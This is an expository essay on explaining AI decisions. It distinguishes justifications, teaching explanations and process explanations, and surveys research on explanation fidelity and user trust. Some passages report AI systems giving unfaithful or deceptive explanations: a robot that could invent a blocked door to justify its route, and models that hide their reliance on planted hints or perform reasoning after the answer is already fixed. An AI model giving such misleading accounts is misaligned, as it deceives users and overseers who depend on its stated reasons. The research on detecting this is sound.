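# Explaining an AI's decision and teaching the problem behind it

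## Two purposes of an AI's explanation

An explanation of an AI system's decision is an account, in words, pictures or numbers, of why the system made that decision rather than another. People want explanations for several reasons, and two of them call for quite different explanations. A doctor deciding whether to act on a diagnostic program's recommendation needs grounds for accepting or rejecting that one recommendation. A medical student seeing the same recommendation wants to recognise the next similar case without the program, and so needs to know which facts about the patient determined the diagnosis.

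An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions or gives recommendations, such as a chess program or a coding assistant. Its *decision* is the action it chooses or the recommendation it gives in a particular situation. The *domain* is the kind of problem the agent works on, such as a game, a branch of medicine, or a type of programming task. Facts about the domain, such as whether a bacterium responds to an antibiotic, do not depend on the agent. An explanation of a decision can therefore be about the agent, the domain, or both.

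Researchers have long pursued both purposes. MYCIN, an early 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. A later system, GUIDON, added tutorial rules to MYCIN's medical ones to explain diagnostic strategy to students.

Research on explainable AI has mostly aimed to help people understand and trust the agent. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles that report user studies. In the definitions of explainable AI that they collected, the most common words for its aim were "understand" (15 times), "transparency" (8), "interpretable" (5) and "trust" (4). Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted 97 papers by what they measured: trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance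 of human and AI. None of these categories covers how well the person does alone afterwards. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, found goals ranging from trustworthiness to regulatory compliance but few mentions of learning. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, had already complained that the literature largely ignored explanations that teach. Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, still describe justifying outputs as the usual purpose of explanations in AI, whereas in everyday software explanations more often help people learn to use the program.

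Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, describe the other case, in which a user watches an agent play in order to understand the problem and has no particular interest in the agent. They argue that an explanation for this user should emphasise the properties of the situation that were crucial to the decision, how those properties generalise, and what sort of response handles them best. Their example is Ludii, a software system with a database of more than 1,400 games. Many lesser-known games, such as archaeological finds and new designs, have no body of expert advice, so anyone who wants to play them well has little but the agent to learn from.

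### One position, explained twice

Noughts and crosses is small enough for a reader to check every claim by hand. Two players, X and O, take turns marking a square on a three-by-three grid, and the first to fill a row, a column or a diagonal wins. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 by rows. X holds 1 and 5, O holds 2 and 9, and it is X's turn.

| X | O | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | **X** | **6** |
| **7** | **8** | **O** |

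The agent, playing X, takes 7. A user who wants to know whether that was a good move could get this explanation:

> X has five legal moves. Two of them, 4 and 7, force a win. The other three allow O to draw.

A *justification* is an explanation meant to give the user grounds for accepting a particular decision as good. Working agents already produce text of the same form. The agent that Kowalski and colleagues built for Ludii explained one of its moves in the board game Breakthrough by counting 23 available moves, of which one was a proven win, 15 were slightly advantageous, five were balanced and two were slightly disadvantageous. It then named the winning move, H6-H7, and the most likely continuation. The player still had to work out what in the position made H6-H7 a winning move.

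A user who wants to get better at the game could get this instead:

> Taking 7 leaves X with two lines that each need one more mark: 1-4-7, which needs 4, and 3-5-7, which needs 3. O can block only one of them, and O cannot win first because it has no line that needs just one more mark.

This is a *teaching explanation*, one meant to make the user better at solving problems in the domain without the agent. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, call a line with two marks of one player and an empty third square a *pair*, and their game-learning program learned a winning rule with the same content as this explanation. They also asked people to describe such moves in their own words, and graded the answers. "This move gives me a pair" is their example of an answer at the second-lowest level. An answer at the top level had to get the causal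 relations right, for instance by connecting the two pairs with the fact that the opponent can block only one. In the explanation of 7, the sentence about blocking makes this connection and so shows the user why having two pairs matters.

All five moves, with the pairs they give X, look like this. O has no pair after any of them.

| X takes | Kind of square | X's pairs afterwards | Result if both sides then play well |
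|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | corner | 3-5-7 | draw |
| 4 | edge | 1-4-7 and 4-5-6 | X wins |
| 6 | edge | 4-5-6 | draw |
| 7 | corner | 1-4-7 and 3-5-7 | X wins |
| 8 | edge | none | draw |

A reader of the justification can accept 7 without studying the board, because no move is better if the counts are right. But if the text didn't mention 4, the same reader would have to find a second winning move by trial and error.

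A reader of the teaching explanation can find 4 without help by looking for another square that makes two pairs. This reader also sees that it did not matter that 7 is a corner. Square 3 is a corner too, but taking it makes only one pair, which O blocks, and the game ends in a draw. A beginner who watches the agent play 7 might learn the lesson "take a corner". An attentive reader of the justification can find evidence against that lesson, because 4, an edge square, is listed among the wins and 3 is not, but won't find a better rule there.

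On a board this small, the teaching explanation is also a good reason to accept 7, since a reader can check it in a few seconds. On larger problems, the reason to accept an answer and the explanation that teaches the problem can differ. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, held that a map built from polynomials can be undone by another such map whenever a certain determinant, computed from the first map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced an explicit map in three dimensions that refutes the conjecture, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs mechanically. This verification is as good a reason to accept it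 as mathematics has, but it doesn't explain why a counterexample should look like this one. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen looked for reasons in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They found that some simple properties account for which monomials (products of powers of the variables) occur in the map, but they found no explanation for the numbers in front of those monomials.

### What decided the matter

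The learner takes away the teaching explanation's account of the *decisive properties*. A decisive property is a feature of the situation that, if it were different, would make another action best. One finds these properties by changing the situation slightly and working out the best action again.

Suppose O's mark on 2 had been on 4, with everything else as before. O now stands on the line 1-4-7, so taking 7 gives X one pair where it used to give two. O blocks at 3 and the game is a draw. The winning moves are now 2 and 3. It was decisive, then, that the line 1-4-7 was open to X. (The altered board is the original one flipped over the diagonal 1-5-9. A player who has merely memorised "take 7" fails on what is in effect the same problem.)

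Suppose O's mark on 2 had been on 6 instead. Taking 7 would still give X two pairs, but X would lose at once, because O would hold 6 and 9 and could complete the column by taking 3. X would have to take 3 first, which would block O and also win, since it would make pairs on 1-2-3 and 3-5-7. In the original position, then, taking 7 wins partly because O has no pair afterward. The teaching explanation needs its last sentence to make this clear, since a learner who knew only about X's two lines would take 7 in the changed position and lose.

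Some changes to the board don't matter. For example, if O's mark had been on 8, X would still win by taking 7, which would block O's bottom row and make the same two pairs as before. The exact square of O's mark matters only because of the lines it closes to X and the lines it helps O fill. It is harder to establish how far such a property applies beyond one board than to establish it on that board.

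### How the agent got there

The justification and the teaching explanation of 7 are both about the position, so they are true however the agent found the move. A *process explanation* describes how the agent actually reached its decision, and it could vary greatly between agents that choose 7. One agent might play out every possible continuation, find that 4 and 7 both win, and pick between them at random. Its process explanation should include the random pick, which is the only true answer to why it took 7 and not 4 but doesn't help someone learning the game. Another agent might follow a fixed list of priorities: complete a line if possible, otherwise block, otherwise make two pairs at once. Its process explanation would be very close to the teaching explanation. A neural network might reach 7 through thousands of multiplications, with no step that corresponds to a line or a block.

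*On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that an explanation of a decision can be independent of how the agent reached it, especially when the agent is a black box such as a neural network. Sheh and Monteath's classification likewise separates the source of the explanatory information (the deciding process itself or a later reconstruction) from whether the explanation justifies or teaches. Their notion of teaching is wider than the one illustrated here, because it includes any explanation that goes beyond a specific decision or group of decisions, even one that only shows the user where the agent tends to switch from one answer to another. Someone could learn a lot about when a noughts-and-crosses program switches between moves and still play the game badly.

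A process explanation can also be a poor justification. In Gomoku, a game in which players try to line up five stones, Kowalski and colleagues' agent chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning. According to its explanation, 95 other moves had higher estimates, the best of them by 45.09 percentage points. The agent rejected them because they did slightly worse on a second statistic, which pools a move's results from different points in the simulated games. This explanation may accurately describe how the program weighs its numbers, but a player who does not know why the second statistic deserves such weight has, if anything, a reason to distrust the move.

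Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, use notation that helps distinguish these kinds of explanation. The function *f* assigns each situation its correct answer, *g* assigns it the model's answer, and *z* indicates where the two differ. They had classification in mind, where one answer is correct, but in a game several moves can be equally good, so *f* has to return a set. For the position above, *f* gives {4, 7} and *g* gives 7, which is in the set, so there is no error. A process explanation is about *g*, a justification is about *z* at a single point (whether the agent is right in this situation), and a teaching explanation is about *f*.

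Chen and colleagues observe that existing explanations mostly derive from *g*. This limits their use for teaching and can also mislead students. If the agent had taken 3 because it wrongly evaluated that as a winning move, a faithful account of its reasoning would have been a correct process explanation, but a student who learned from it would have learned the mistake.

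## Deciding which explanation the user needs

A designer has to know what the user wants from an explanation before deciding what to put in it. One of the clearest lists of goals users may have comes from research on case-based reasoning (CBR), in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt set out five such goals in 2005. In *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*, Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt apply them to their program CREEK, which recognises situations on a hospital ward by comparing them with stored ones.

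| Goal | What the explanation conveys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | how the system reached its answer | CREEK shows which people, roles and times the new situation shares with a stored one |
| Justification | why the answer is a good one | CREEK shows why it treats 10:02 and 10:40 as close: it rates them 95% similar, given a range from 09:50 to 16:10 |
| Relevance | why a question matters | a program that diagnoses computer faults explains why it is asking for a particular detail |
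| Conceptualisation | what a term means | CREEK shows that "SPL8" is a nurse |
| Learning | how the domain works | none in CREEK |

A user whose goal is transparency needs a process explanation, and one whose goal is learning needs a teaching explanation. Relevance and conceptualisation mostly help with the other goals. For example, a ward manager who doesn't know that SPL8 is a person can't check CREEK's answer or learn anything from it.

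Kofod-Petersen and colleagues set learning apart because it concerns the user's interest in the domain rather than the system's behaviour. They thought it mattered mainly for tutoring programs and chose to work on relevance next. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake narrowed the goals to transparency and justification. They classified 16 projects, including the fault-diagnosis program in the table, by whether the explanation concerns the system's process or its result. An explanation of the domain for its own sake would fit neither category.

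But people also learn from agents that nobody built as tutors. Kowalski and colleagues call chess the most common example among games of people studying an agent to understand the problem. Players run their own games through programs that compare their moves with the machine's, point out mistakes and show how to avoid them. Kowalski and colleagues consider these programs far from perfect, but note that players at many levels use them. They also expect explanations of the domain to help developers, who could use what they learn about a game to design a better algorithm for it. Sheh and Monteath instead want teaching explanations to help people decide whether to trust a system on cases that nobody has yet seen it handle.

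### The user's next act

It is often easier to find out what the user will do next than to pick a goal from a list. Three possibilities cover most cases:

- The user will accept or reject this decision, and needs a justification.
- The user will predict what the agent does in other situations, or repair it, and needs a process explanation.
- The user will face the next case without the agent, and needs a teaching explanation.

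*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) offers some support for starting from the user. It draws on the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who treated explaining as communication in which one party supplies the knowledge that another has requested. On his account, an explanation need not be complete if the recipient doesn't require it. The request is often just the word "why", and knowing what the person will do next helps to work out what they mean by it.

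A doctor deciding whether to follow a program's recommendation about admitting a patient probably knows the medicine already, so a general lesson on when to admit patients would only delay her. But she cannot see which facts the program had or how strongly they favour its answer. Gates and Leake describe a system by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh whose explanations suit her. For decisions about hospital admission and discharge, it presented a past case, a text about the features that made this case more or less relevant to the present one, and a level of confidence. If the doctor knows that her patient has a heart condition and sees that the program had no record of it, she has a reason to overrule the program. The missing record is a fact about the agent, but it belongs in the justification because it helps her judge the decision.

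A chess student who reviews a lost game with an engine will play the next one without it. If the engine rates her move at +0.3 and its own at +1.8, she can tell that she went wrong, but not what she should have noticed. She needs an explanation of what made the engine's move better, for instance that her opponent's king had no escape square, in terms she can apply to other positions. She has little use for an account of how the engine searched. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty similarly suggest that, for learning in general, it may not be necessary to explain a system's algorithm at all, and that in some applications it could be enough to tell people the model's limitations or let them probe it.

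If the same student were about to play a match against that engine, she would need to predict its moves. Learning about a blind spot specific to that engine would then help her more than learning a sound principle of chess.

An engineer debugging an agent has to find a fault and work out where else it will appear. A plausible explanation can be worse than none for this purpose, because one reconstructed from outside the agent may fit every observed decision and still be wrong about the next. Sheh and Monteath point out that the engineer can generally discover where such an explanation goes wrong only by trying more cases. Rosenfeld and Richardson consider raw traces of a system's reasoning, the earliest form of explanation by agents, better suited to debugging than to other uses.

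The engineer may also need to know how the agent came to reason as it does. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Highlighting the parts of the image that led to this mistake would help somewhat, but an account of the training data behind it could be more useful, because it might show which other objects the robot will get wrong and how to correct it. In another example, someone asks a service robot why it went the long way around a building, and it answers that Fred told it to go that way last week. An engineer can use this answer to change how the robot stores instructions, but a visitor who wants to know the best way around the building learns almost nothing from it.

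### Working code or a lesson in coding

It is harder to tell what a user will do next when people with different purposes make the same request. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that removes duplicate entries from a list and keeps the rest in order. If she has to put the function into a program today, she needs working code, perhaps with a test result that gives her a reason to use it. If she has an exam next week and can't bring the assistant, she needs the idea behind the code, which is that the function can record the entries it has already processed in a structure where it can look one up without searching them all. She might also have to modify this code in a month, and for that she needs to understand how this particular program works, even if she doesn't want to become a better programmer.

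Developers of general-purpose assistants have had to decide how their models should handle such requests. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In an example from *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, the developer of an application makes the choice by telling the model to act as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student, withhold the full solution and give hints one step at a time. In a later version, OpenAI (2025) used a bare request for code to show why a model needs default instructions. Without context, the assistant could reasonably give a detailed explanation or just code that runs.

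*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the guidance in the current version, from October 29, 2026, around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", and OpenAI has added a default on supporting it. Taken alone, this value favours teaching the problem. But OpenAI calls another of the five values, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach, and this favours giving working code to someone who wants it. A new subsection on context explains how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what a person intends. A programmer who mentioned her exam yesterday should therefore be more likely to get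 an explanation today.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so the examples don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. A request for code from someone who has given no sign of why she wants it is one such case.

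*Claude's Constitution* addresses the programmer more directly. It sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should avoid fostering reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is against their interest. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but the document also lists unnecessary clarifying questions in simple tasks among the signs of an overcautious assistant.

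This guidance can affect Claude's behaviour through training, since Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes how Claude uses the constitution to produce training data. But Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

For the programmer, Anthropic's guidance gives nearly the same result as considering what she will do next. Claude should supply the code unless something suggests that she wants to write the next function herself. This default is worse for people who would like to learn but never say so. An assistant could help them by supplying the code and offering, in one line, to explain the idea. Reflective endorsement is harder to apply, because a student who asks for finished homework clearly wants it now but may regret having received it when the exam comes.

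### Does every good justification teach?

One could object that justifications and teaching explanations are really the same thing. Step by step, the argument is:

1. To judge a decision, a person must be able to tell whether it is good.
2. Nobody can tell whether a decision is good without understanding the domain.
3. A good justification enables the user to judge the decision.
4. A good justification must therefore give the user an understanding of the domain.
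5. Someone who understands a domain better can solve its problems better.
6. Every good justification therefore teaches, and designers need no separate category of teaching explanation.

On this view, an explanation that persuades people to accept a decision but teaches them nothing is simply a bad justification.

The argument overlooks users who already have the understanding they need. Rosenfeld and Richardson discuss a neural network that compares two pictures and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Most people cannot follow how it reached the score. But if the system shows the user both pictures, she can see how alike they are, and Rosenfeld and Richardson count this as a sufficient explanation. She judges the score with an ability she already had, and the explanation does not make her better at comparing pictures.

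Recognising a good answer can also take much less understanding than finding one. A completed Sudoku is correct if it keeps the printed digits and has each digit from 1 to 9 once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Someone who knows only these rules can check a program's solution in a few minutes and be certain that it is right, but they will find the next puzzle as hard to solve as before. Similarly, the programmer who runs good tests on her new function may have excellent grounds for using the code and still be unable to write it herself.

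People can sometimes accept a decision with almost no understanding of the domain. Someone who doesn't know what a determinant is can still rely on the proof checker's verification of the Jacobian counterexample. A defender of the objection could reply that this person is trusting the checker, not judging the mathematics. That is a fair use of "judge", but if judging means assessing a decision on its merits, then some good justifications don't enable the user to judge, because they provide grounds of another kind. The argument therefore works only if it uses "judge" in two different senses.

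Some lessons also do little to justify the decision they come from. Suppose a chess engine moves a knight from a4, on the edge of the board, to c5, with the explanation that a knight attacks four squares from a4 and eight from c5. A beginner who remembers this will probably place knights better in later games. But it is a weak reason to accept the move, because the beginner can't rule out a reply that wins the queen. A medical student working through last year's cases has no decision to accept or reject, but may still learn a great deal.

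Still, the objection holds for users who want to assess a decision on its merits but don't yet know enough to do so. Kowalski and colleagues point out that to convince someone a decision is rational, an explanation has to rely on what that person knows about the problem. If the person lacks that knowledge, the explanation must supply it or offer other evidence, such as a checked proof or the agent's record on similar cases. An explanation that does neither may still be persuasive. Rosenfeld and Richardson allow justifications to persuade by argument, without any connection to how the system decided. A user who knows nothing of the domain and has no outside check cannot tell whether a persuasive argument supports a right or wrong answer.

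One text can therefore serve both purposes, as the explanation of square 7 did in noughts and crosses. Some users need both. A trainee doctor, for example, has to decide on a patient's treatment today and will have to make such decisions alone next year. She needs grounds for accepting or rejecting the recommendation before treatment begins, but the full lesson can wait until afterwards if it would take too long.

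## Writing a justification

Grounds for accepting or rejecting a decision have four parts: what the agent chose, which other options were serious, what evidence separates them, and how uncertain that evidence is. Suppose a navigation agent recommends route B for the drive to work. A justification with all four parts could be:

> I recommend route B, which takes about 15 minutes. Route A is closed, according to the city's notice this morning. Route E would take about 18 minutes and route C about 20. The times are based on current traffic and can be off by two minutes either way.

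The user can do something with each part. She can look up the notice and spot that a route she knows is missing from the list. She can also see that E is nearly as fast as B, so she loses little by taking E if it goes past the bakery. If she were told just "Take B, the fastest route", she could only obey or refuse.

The sentence about uncertainty makes people less willing to follow the advice, so a designer who wants to build trust may be tempted to cut it. A better aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the agent's decision when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If an agent is right in six cases out of ten, a user who trusts it completely will also be right in six, however good the explanations are. To do better, she has to catch some of the four errors, and an explanation that raises her trust equally in all ten cases makes this harder. More trust helps someone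 who would otherwise reject good advice, but it can't make her more accurate than the agent.

### How much to tell the user

Most users already know some of what a full justification contains. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) describes *model reconciliation*, a formal account of explanation that can be used to work out how much a particular user needs. The account starts from the fact that a plan can be best in the agent's model of a task but look foolish in the user's.

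A model here consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the possible actions with their conditions, effects and costs. Write *M* for the agent's model and *U* for the user's. (Strictly, *U* is the agent's estimate of what the user believes.) C(π, *M*) is the cost of a plan π in model *M*, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and C\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. The agent has chosen a plan that is optimal in its own model:

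C(π, *M*) = C\*(*M*)

An explanation is a set of corrections *E*. Each correction changes one item in *U* to match *M*, and together they must make the plan optimal for the user as well:

C(π, *U* + *E*) = C\*(*U* + *E*)

Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation that meets this condition *complete*. After making its corrections, the user can't find a better plan than the agent's. The *minimally complete* explanation is the complete one with the fewest corrections. To find it, their algorithm starts from the user's model and tries sets of corrections, smallest first. It works out the best plan for each set and stops when the agent's plan is best.

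The four routes are enough to do this by hand. The user believes that A is the fastest, and has the wrong idea about three of the four:

| Route | User's belief | Fact | User's belief after the minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | closed | closed |
| B | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| C | 12 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| E | 25 minutes | 18 minutes | 25 minutes |

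If the agent corrects only A, the user will prefer C, which she thinks takes 12 minutes. If it corrects only C, she will still prefer A. Correcting E makes no difference to whether B looks best, because E is slower than B in both models. The minimal explanation is therefore "A is closed and C takes 20 minutes today", and it leaves the user believing that E takes 25 minutes. (Had she asked only why the agent preferred B to A, correcting A would have been enough.)

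The next day B closes as well. The user compares C, which takes 20 minutes, with E, which she thinks takes 25, and chooses C. E would have taken 18. The justification she received the day before was correct and complete, since it showed that B was the best route, but it taught her too little to choose well without the agent.

A stricter condition in the same framework doesn't solve this. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further true correction can make the plan look wrong again. In their example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, and tucking also makes it crouch. A user who knows only that the arm must be tucked will accept the plan "tuck, then move". If she later learns that the robot must also crouch, she will think the plan lacks a step, because nobody told her that tucking makes the robot crouch. A monotonic explanation prevents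 this. But the explanation of route B is already monotonic, since B stays the best route when the user learns the truth about E. The user made the mistake on a day when the facts had changed, and monotonicity only covers further corrections about the day of the original decision.

Only a full list of the differences between the two models would have included E. With four routes, the full list is just one clause longer, but a real agent's model may differ from the user's in thousands of ways, most of which will never matter to her. Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* that a minimal explanation leaves known misconceptions uncorrected, and that people go on to base decisions on them.

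People don't always explain so sparingly themselves. Sreedharan and colleagues asked participants to explain a robot's path through a damaged building to a teammate with an outdated map. Most explanations from the 12 participants given no restriction listed every difference between the maps, while most from the 10 told to use as little information as necessary were minimally complete. In a second study, 27 participants judged whether a robot's path was the best one, and those who asked for an explanation were usually right. This supports minimal explanations as justifications, but the participants never had to plan a path themselves afterwards, so the study couldn't detect the kind of mistake the driver made when B closed.

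An agent can also easily meet the formal condition dishonestly. If it falsely told the driver that B takes nine minutes, that single correction would make B the best route in her model, whereas an honest justification needs two corrections. Sreedharan and colleagues exclude this by requiring every correction to agree with the agent's model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati examine what happens without that requirement. In one of their examples, a robot takes a strange detour to a swimming pool and could justify it with two true reports of rubble or one invented report of a blocked door. The invented report is shorter and convinces the supervisor equally well.

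Honest corrections can also mislead if the agent's model is wrong. Suppose A reopened an hour ago and takes 10 minutes again, but the agent's model has not been updated. The same two corrections will persuade the user to take B, and she will arrive five minutes later than if she had ignored them.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A route planner can report the times and closures it compared, because it stores them in that form. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the agent computed.

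Fidelity matters in a justification because the user often judges the decision by the reasons given. For example, a hospital program might recommend discharging a patient and cite normal blood pressure and temperature, when the deciding input was a remark in the notes that the ward needed beds. A doctor who carefully confirms both readings might then agree without having checked the input that determined the recommendation. Fidelity matters less when the user can check the decision itself, as with a completed Sudoku, which the user can verify without knowing how the program found the digits.

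In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested language models by planting a hint in a question and looking for it in the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises this study and an earlier one as showing that models frequently base their answer on the hint without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer.

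Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for that difference inside two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through its reasoning. They also had another language model read the text written up to that point and judge whether it already indicated a final answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text showed it, while the model went on producing what looked like deliberation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the model reading the text improved together as the reasoning went on.

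Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch with a number that is near 0 when both improve at the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the mismatch almost disappeared on hard questions in the first model but only about halved in the second. They also found that backtracking or sudden realisation in the text occurred almost only in answers where the probe showed a large shift. Such passages are therefore better evidence of real uncertainty than a steady review of the options.

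An explanation can also reveal something about how a model decides without being a complete record. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Then they took another record from the same data that differed in at most two features, and asked five other models to predict the first model's answer to it, with and without the explanation. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

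gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanation contains some information unavailable from outside.

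But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle did not govern the model's choices, so it would have misled anyone who accepted the first decision because of it.

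*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, and considers it unlikely that such explanations come from genuine introspection. It also points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. Its scepticism about introspection is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' findings, because an explanation can improve predictions without coming from introspection. Faithfulness also varies between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, though the test used only one type of hint and one set of questions. A designer who includes a model's own account in a justification should therefore present it as the model's account and add evidence that the user can check separately.

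An unfaithful account may still teach true things about the domain. If the noughts-and-crosses program picks 7 at random and a language model then attributes the choice to X's two lines, the account misstates why the program chose 7, but a learner can still use it in the next game. Likewise, a model may write a correct derivation for an answer it had already reached. A student who can follow the derivation can learn from it and use it to justify the answer, whether or not the model used it. But a reader who can't follow it, and takes it as a sign that the model reasoned carefully, needs it to reflect how the model actually reached the answer.

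### When the agent is wrong

Readers are poor judges of which explanations are faithful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation of a problem but could not solve it themselves. There were five groups of 25 participants. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of which were wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment.

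One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterward, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answer. Yet participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with only 56.5% for R1's reasoning.

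| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. These results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lower with every kind of explanation than with none. It was 47.3% without an explanation, 43.9% with the one-sided argument and 40.9%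 with arguments on both sides.

The two-sided version is the most promising because it was the only one that clearly improved the results in both columns. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and with so few judgments, chance alone would often produce a seven-point gap between groups. Even with arguments on both sides, participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

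*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which people had information that the AI lacked. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined who was worth hiring. Participants studied ten past decisions. In each round they chose, saw the AI's recommendation, and chose again, earning money for every correct choice. For the first 20 rounds they had only the education and experience scores, as the AI did. For the next 20 they also had the personality fit score, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

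One group saw no reasoning, another saw brief reasoning, and a third saw extensive reasoning. In the second half, participants agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final choices without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. All three groups corrected the AI more often in this half, as they should have, but the groups that saw reasoning did so less. Knowing the personality score raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

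Some of that difference may come from a better starting point, because Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI had the same information as the participants and used it better. A better starting point less easily explains the agreement rates, because the reasoning could not contain anything about personality fit and so gave participants no grounds to discount the score that only they could see. The length of the reasoning also made little difference, which suggests that people responded at least as much to the fact that the AI had reasoned as to what the reasoning contained.

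But higher reliance is sometimes an improvement. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI's prediction, and compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. One group saw scores for how much each feature of the house had affected the prediction. Two groups saw *counterfactuals*, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. A point counterfactual names a single value ("with 12 square metres more, the predicted price would have passed 400,000 euros"), and an interval counterfactual gives a range ("with 10 to 25 square metres more").

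Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations, and only the interval group let the AI make the estimate significantly more often. This extra reliance probably helped, since participants made larger errors on average when they relied on themselves. But the experiment measured how often people relied on the AI, so it doesn't show whether they did so in the right cases. When the researchers hid three of the ten features of a house, the interval group's extra reliance disappeared.

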